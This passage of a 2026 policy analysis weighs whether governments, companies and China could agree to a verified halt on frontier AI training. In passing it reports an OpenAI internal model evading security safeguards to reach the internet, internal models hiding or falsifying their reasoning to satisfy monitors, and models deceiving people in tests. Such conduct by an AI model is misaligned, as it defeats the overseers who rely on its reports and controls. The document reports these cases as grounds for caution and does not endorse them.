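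In September 2026 several current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of this within a decade at above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. Colleagues who disagreed had less reason to speak out, so these warnings can't show how common the view is. Repeating the 2023 question about pace, with a halt as one of the answers, would be much more informative.

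## Companies and the US government

Despite public unease, Plan S does not yet have a powerful American backer. The leading AI companies have asked for slower development, or for the means to slow it, but not for a halt. President Trump opposes strict regulation, and Senator Sanders's bill to pause development would apply only to the United States.

### Who would have to agree

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, points out that the companies could in theory slow development of their models at any time. But a company that stopped alone would lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, so a halt would almost certainly have to come from the government.

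An alarmed president could not halt frontier AI development by order alone. Friedman lists the obstacles in his critique of Plan A: private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear claims about property and constitutional rights, and states influence energy and construction.

Presidents can sometimes move fast. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that officials had to use export-control law because the United States has no law specific to AI safety. The ban blocked finished models and left companies free to train new ones, which is the opposite of what Plan S would do. Export law would be a much weaker basis for stopping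 an American company from training a model in Texas.

An agreement with China would also be difficult to ratify as a formal treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. New START, a 2010 nuclear weapons treaty with Russia, got 71. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without seeking the Senate's consent to a treaty, and Trump left the deal in 2018. A halt that has to last for a decade would be very vulnerable to the same kind of withdrawal.

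Plan S would probably face less trouble in court than plans to destroy chips. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a company would have a strong claim for compensation if the government destroyed its chips. Under Plan S, the company would keep its data centres and could still sell access to its existing models.

### What the companies have asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having an option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It endorsed having this option, not using it, although The Straits Times ran the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Anthropic's condition for a pause was that major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. Anthropic expected this to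 be harder than nuclear arms control, because training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

Six days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought the government might need tougher rules later.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They warned that automated research might push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need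 to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

People who disagree about what to do next could all sign the request. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, while Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The request would still help Plan S, because inspectors would need many of the same tools to verify a halt.

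By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately, and in an essay on the 12th he proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with much the same access as employees, and check that it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A joint system for testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

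Amodei argued that if democracies slowed down without China by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei thinks this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown within that limit could gain about a year at most, while Plan S would last for several years or longer.

The other companies' leaders briefly endorsed the essay. Berkowitz quotes Elon Musk's "Dario is right" and Sam Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them specified how slow development should be.

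### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely, he writes, "we would stop".

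He proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
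- Capability thresholds stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The last principle comes closest to a halt. If alignment research made no progress for five years, the thresholds could keep American companies from training stronger models for that whole time. But officials would have to conclude repeatedly that safety had fallen short, while large companies argued the opposite. Under Plan S, the ban would apply from the start and cover other countries too.

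The waiting period would only slow development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If each generation of models helps build the next, a wait of *w* days allows at most 365/*w* generations a year, however fast the models work.

| Waiting period | Most generations possible in a year | Longest delay to a 120-day cycle |
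|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12% |
| 60 days | 6 | 50% |
| 90 days | 4 | 75% |

A 14-day wait would barely slow a company that needs four months to build each model, though a wait of 60 or 90 days could slow it considerably. Any of these waits would matter much more if automated research shortened that cycle to a week or two, which is when people would most want to slow AI development. Even then, a 90-day wait would allow up to four generations a year, which could take AI a long way. A company could also weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

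Anthropic has made other sacrifices. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a separate pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that pauses releases can still use its best models for its own research, which is what Plan S would most need to prevent.

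OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

| Statement in 2026 | What its authors want | How it falls short of Plan S |
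|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | An option to slow down or temporarily pause | They don't ask anyone to use the option |
| Employees, July | Tools for pacing automated AI development | They don't ask for any particular pace |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators, shared limits and talks with China | Training continues |
| Amodei, November | A law with waiting periods and safety thresholds | Training continues while safety keeps up, and only American law applies |
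| Altman and Brockman, November | Changing limits on how intelligent AI can become | Companies may still build AI smarter than people, up to the limit |

### The White House

Trump dismissed the companies' September proposal within a day. He told journalists in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen, but also said, "We can put guardrails".

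The next day Trump called the danger "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang also considers the risks overblown. He has an interest in that view because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, but that doesn't make him wrong.

Trump's objection to international control is a bigger problem for Plan S than his dislike of domestic rules. At the United Nations later that month, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A verified halt with shared inspections would look to him very much like such a scheme.

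On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding. A binding agreement would give the United States its first national rules for frontier AI, but companies that passed their audits could still train any model they liked.

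A voluntary agreement fits Trump's earlier approach. Garekar notes that an executive order Trump signed in June let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. In September, Trump wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a new president takes office then and chooses among the plans, so Trump's opposition doesn't rule out Plan S in that scenario. The AI Futures Project now recommends pausing as soon as possible, but Trump's opposition makes a halt before then unlikely.

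### Congress after the midterms

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it. The Associated Press reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (*"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"*, 2026).

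The bill's pause is weaker than Plan S because it would bind only the United States and would end once the new department had issued its rules. Its ban on superintelligence is stricter than Plan S, which leaves open whether people should eventually build it. The bill would also require the department to work with the State Department towards international bans. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

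The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's summary, include the ability to deceive humans. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so the ban, read broadly, could cover AI that Plan S would leave running, and might go further than the bill's sponsors intend.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. They risk more than the people who signed the July statement, because the leaders of their companies have not asked for a ban.

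The bill had little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities. Democrats will control both houses from January, as *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a halt, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or up to 290 representatives and 67 senators. Until 2029, supporters of a halt therefore need the support of either Trump or many Republicans.

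Not all Democrats support a halt. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wants an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has announced a plan for regulation. Both governors are possible presidential candidates in 2028, so their choice to regulate AI rather than halt its development matters for Plan S.

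Even some groups that campaign on AI risk want weaker restrictions than Sanders does. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

New federal rules are more likely to resemble Amodei's principles than Plan S. One dispute will be over whether federal law should override state laws, as some want, or set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, as Amodei wants. Either way, a single state could not impose much of a halt, because companies barred from training models in California could train them somewhere else.

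### Campaigners for a halt

The clearest support for something like Plan S comes from outside government and industry. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports an appeal for a moratorium on frontier AI. The moratorium would apply worldwide, unlike Sanders's bill, and would cover current frontier AI, unlike the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

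Street protests remain small. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic, which has long recruited people by stressing safety, was not a safe AI laboratory.

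The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s held much larger protests than campaigners for an AI halt have. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side checking the other. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze in 1983. President Reagan opposed the freeze, and it never happened. But in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, and many historians give the movement some of the credit. Campaigners for an AI halt could similarly fail to get one and still push a hostile president towards a narrower agreement.

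### Whether competition law prevents a voluntary halt

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay better models could look similar.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

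Amodei has therefore asked Washington for a waiver. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies don't need one. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," Sacks wrote to them on 13 September. He added that they already had a selfish reason to be cautious, because they could face enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Sacks had left his post by then and couldn't grant or refuse a waiver, but he did much to shape the administration's AI policy.

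Sacks is right that each company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Altman agrees that OpenAI can start on safety without a law or an exemption. But the companies would take a legal risk if they agreed on how long to stop, and no company will stop for years without knowing that its rivals will too.

Competition law is a good reason to doubt that companies could arrange a halt themselves, but it is a poor argument against Plan S. The obstacle largely disappears if the government imposes the halt, because a company that obeys a law against training new models isn't conspiring with its competitors.

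### Whether the leading companies want protection from rivals

Sacks also suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that protect established firms. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which would keep its lead and already does much of the testing he wants to make compulsory. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

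Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose huge fines. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and will not want to offend a future employer. This criticism is convincing against the voluntary scheme but weaker against Amodei's November proposal, which would write the evaluators into law and let testers block training.

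Under a halt, the leading companies would lose most of the growth that investors expect. But if existing models could keep running, rules like those in MIRI's draft agreement would also protect these companies from competition. No rival could legally train a better model, so they could sell the best AI in the world for years while spending almost nothing on development. The companies have not asked for such a halt, presumably because they expect to earn much more if development continues. A government that imposed Plan S should still expect complaints about monopoly, and might have to regulate prices.

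### Investors and the China argument

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced its delays. This suggests that investors can tolerate a six-week postponement, but the delay may have been too short to worry them. They would react very differently to a halt lasting several years.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit, which gives them some legal freedom to slow down. The company would still need money to pay for data centres it had already ordered. Berkowitz thinks there is too much at stake for the industry simply to stop, and that the real choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares partly because he thought the necessary safety work would be easier to do as a private company.

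Plan S would bind China too, so the usual objection that China would take the lead has less force against it. Reaching such an agreement is difficult because somebody has to move first. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, he argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

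If he is right, an American halt would give diplomats more time than the size of the American lead suggests. Chinese companies might take six months to reach the American frontier, but they would then have to advance without new American models to learn from. But a president who tried this would take a considerable political risk, because opponents could blame the halt for every Chinese success.

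### What could change minds

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

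The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree. Worried employees may also be more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' responses are consistent with the story. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models six days later.

Companies that fear releasing their strongest models could keep them internal instead of halting development. One idea under discussion is to do this while letting outsiders benefit from the models indirectly. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but companies could still use the models to develop their successors faster, and fewer outsiders could see what the models can do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

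Politicians would probably take employees' worries more seriously if they could see the evidence behind them. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon executives and demand test results. Requiring companies to disclose serious incidents, as Amodei has proposed, would also help.

Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger, when they might understand it and still care more about power. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack in July supports this criticism to some extent. Amodei gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down, and other companies' leaders agreed with him, but Trump still called the danger a hoax.

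The attack did little damage, however, and a disaster could have a much larger effect. In 2010 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, extended the lives of the country's nuclear power stations. Within days of the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, she ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and by the summer parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. A halt to AI would be much harder, because Germany had other sources of electricity and didn't need a treaty. But Merkel's reversal shows that a leader can change policy quickly after an accident, even one in another country.

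### The odds of adoption

Friedman reports that individual *AI 2040* authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and this broader description may explain their higher figures. If the deal also has a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, the 3 to 15 percent range implies a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt it and it lasts that long without serious impairment.

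Nobody on the team has published an estimate of how likely Plan S is. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the team believes people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Plan S is probably less likely than Plan A in ordinary circumstances, because it needs much the same agreement with China and gives companies and voters fewer benefits. It could be more likely in an emergency, because "stop" is a much simpler instruction than anything in Plan A.

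A rough calculation shows how important an emergency could be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster that is serious but leaves governments able to respond. This figure and the others here are guesses.

| | After a disaster | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| An American president seeks a halt | 70% | 10% |
| China agrees, if asked | 60% | 20% |
| They put it into effect in time | 60% | 40% |
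| Chance of a halt | 25% | 0.8% |

The overall chance of a halt is then 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0.8, or a little under 6 percent, and almost nine tenths of it comes from the cases with a disaster. Better verification, a sympathetic president or a successful campaign could raise the figures in the right-hand column. If they don't, supporters of Plan S would be relying on a disaster that is bad enough to change minds but still leaves time to stop.

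## China and other governments

Plan S can't work without China, which has the second-largest stock of AI chips and the companies closest to the American frontier. In the Plan S story, China agrees once an American president proposes the halt. People who find this believable usually argue that China is behind in computing power, so it would rather stop the race than lose it to an American superintelligence. Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, but they have not asked for a halt.

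### How far behind China is

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Josh You (2026) estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China make up roughly a third of the country's total, which implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

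Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute and assumes that this will rise to 15 percent by 2031. It measures compute by the electricity the chips use, which probably overstates China's share, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that, through about the end of 2025, Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

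A gap of this size is roughly what the chip figures would suggest. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, as assumed earlier, a country with equally good methods and 7.5 times less compute would be

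12 × ln 7.5 / ln 15 ≈ 9 months

behind. Chinese companies seem to do slightly better than that, perhaps because they can learn from American models and publications.

The gap looks tiny by other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model just 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* puts the same gap at 9.3 percent in 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025, so it has grown slightly since then. Even a gap of a few percent can matter a lot if it represents the hardest tasks. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

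### Whether being behind favours a halt

In the race *AI 2040* describes, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. If China followed the same path seven months later, the United States would be the only country with superintelligence for seven months, which might be long enough to disable every Chinese project. A halt would remove that danger to China.

Kokotajlo gives another reason in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, which is that AI could turn on its developers or help somebody seize power at home. Nuclear weapons are not very dangerous to the country that owns them, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. Kokotajlo has American democracy in mind, but the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure that nobody can rival its authority, so the same fear should be at least as strong in Beijing. He compares the cooperation he hopes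 for to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together constantly even though Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. But those two countries were already fighting the same enemy, whereas most leaders still regard the danger from superintelligence as hypothetical.

The history of arms control gives less reason for hope, because countries that were behind have often refused limits that would keep them behind. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. China denounced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as a trick to preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in 1964. It did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

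Being behind is therefore a reason to accept a halt only if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is close and that they can't build it in time. If they think it is decades away, they will believe they have time to catch up. They might also accept a halt because they think nobody will be able to control superintelligence, but that reason depends little on who is ahead.

### Reasons to refuse

In the Brookings collection, Ryan Hass expects China not to settle for second place, and he thinks American export controls have sped up its drive to make its own technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they may still buy, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. Bessent believes that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve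 humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China is unlikely to catch up, but Chinese planners may judge their prospects differently. MIRI's draft agreement would also ban the design of better AI chips, which would keep China behind in the industry it most wants to build.

AI is central to Chinese economic policy too. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing models under Plan S, which weakens the objection that a halt would conflict with these targets. A country that cares mainly about using AI would lose less from a halt than one whose stock market depends on building better AI.

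Inspection may be harder for China to accept. A weaker country has some reason to hide how weak it is, and China has long been more secretive about its nuclear forces than the United States. In 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have defended even the current AI talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could use the same argument against letting inspectors into data centres.

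China's leaders also suspect that Americans who talk about safety want to keep the US lead in AI. Amodei's September essay gave them grounds, because it called for cooperation with China while urging the United States to keep denying it advanced chips. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a veiled attempt to hold China back (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs could strain improving relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

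A verified halt might let the United States make China a better offer by selling it more chips in return for stopping. The United States restricts chip sales largely because China could use the chips to train powerful models. Selling more chips to a Chinese data centre would be less dangerous if inspectors could confirm that it only ran existing models. But if the deal collapsed, China would have a much bigger stock of chips. The low demand for H200s also suggests that China may value American chips less than it once did.

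### What Chinese officials, companies and scientists say

The Chinese government set out its position most fully in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan's 13 points encourage countries to build computing infrastructure, share open-source models, agree on technical standards and help poorer countries use AI. China also calls for risk assessments and a widely accepted framework for managing risks, but the plan does not limit training or propose a pause. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which could one day supervise a halt, though China wants it to help AI spread.

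Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September to the American company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI". His reply is little evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer to halt on equal terms, even though it sounds like a rejection. Nobody had made China such an offer, and Guo was answering a question about Amodei, who had warned that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

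Parts of the Chinese government take the danger of AI seriously. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Official safety guidelines published in 2025 mention that people could lose control of AI. But the security risks the ministry has in mind may be leaks and foreign interference as much as loss of control, and it could deal with all of these without stopping development.

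Chinese AI companies describe their ambitions much as American ones do. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Neither was responding to a proposed halt, but Plan S would require their companies to give up these ambitions.

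The clearest Chinese support for a ban comes from scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is prominent enough to have exchanged letters with Xi. Chinese scientists may be able to persuade leaders privately, but they can't campaign publicly against government policy as American scientists can.

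### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have reached several agreements on AI since 2024.

| Date and place | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | People must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start a new round of talks on AI safety |
| September 2026, Washington | To set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
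| November 2026, Shenzhen | To involve people in any major military operation that uses AI |

None of these agreements restricts training. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results from Washington, which includes the AI dialogue alongside cooperation on drug crime and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Jordan Mills (2026) reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments".

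US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These exchanges could help with a later halt, since inspectors and engineers would already know each other. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), so either side could easily start trading concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs.

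The incident channel could let one government ask the other about a suspicious event before reacting to it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither side has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The channel would also be of little use if one side declined to answer, as China's defense minister did in February 2023 when the US defense secretary called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

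*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes a broader agreement in Shenzhen, but the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't use the phrase "minimum guardrails". It reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

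An agreement to prohibit superintelligence would need to start by defining it, and Trump's use of the term could cause confusion. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as its statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising, but the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons suggests that progress could be slow. R. David Edelman writes in the Brookings collection that the agreement followed careful and often halting talks, sustained by people outside government. The result was a pledge that neither country can check. A halt with inspectors in data centres would take much longer to negotiate, unless an emergency made both governments hurry.

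### The states that make chips

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have far more influence over a halt than their AI companies alone would give them, because the chip supply chain depends on their firms. If any of these countries stopped exporting, production of the best chips would soon stall, but the millions of chips already in data centres would keep working.

Two of these states, the Netherlands and Japan, used this power against China in 2023, when they tightened controls on exports of chipmaking equipment under American pressure. China would need some assurance that all four would enforce a halt equally against the United States, because three of them rely on it for protection and the fourth is its NATO ally.

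China can also retaliate. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factories in China, carmakers around the world began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order within weeks. A small country that tried to enforce a halt by itself might have to give up just as quickly.

Taiwan has the most to fear from the negotiations. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen, and China might ask for concessions on the island in return for joining a halt. Taiwan's chip industry also gives the United States a reason to defend it. Plan S would partly preserve that reason, since data centres would still need replacement chips, but dismantling the supply chain would remove it.

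None of the four governments has proposed a halt. South Korea came closest when it co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level that each company set for itself.

### The states that host data centres

A halt can't leave out any country with even 1 percent of the world's AI compute. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the world has 200 million H100 equivalents in 2029, and 1 percent of that is 2 million, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. *Europe 2031* assumes that Europe will have about 5 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031, and countries other than the United States and China about 11 percent.

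The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It could run about 3.6 million H100s, at the earlier estimate of 700 megawatts per 500,000, which is well above China's total at the end of 2025. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia see AI as part of their future after oil, so they would dislike a halt. But both need American licences to buy the chips, which gives Washington a lot of influence over them. Plan S would also let them keep selling access to existing models.

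The European Union has the strictest general AI law of any major market. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it can't stop the company from training another one in the United States.

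India matters more for its many users and engineers than for its chips. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. A halt that left American and Chinese companies with the only frontier models would probably remind Indian officials of that treaty. Cheap, guaranteed access to those models might be enough to persuade them to support a halt.

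Many of these countries have signed declarations about AI's risks. In 2023, the United States, China, India and the European Union all signed one at Bletchley Park in Britain that warned of potentially catastrophic harm. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and India signed a statement on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign. Stated support for international governance is therefore widespread, and China has lately been more willing than the United States to express it. But signing these statements does not prevent a government from building the biggest data centre it can afford.

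### Starting without both great powers

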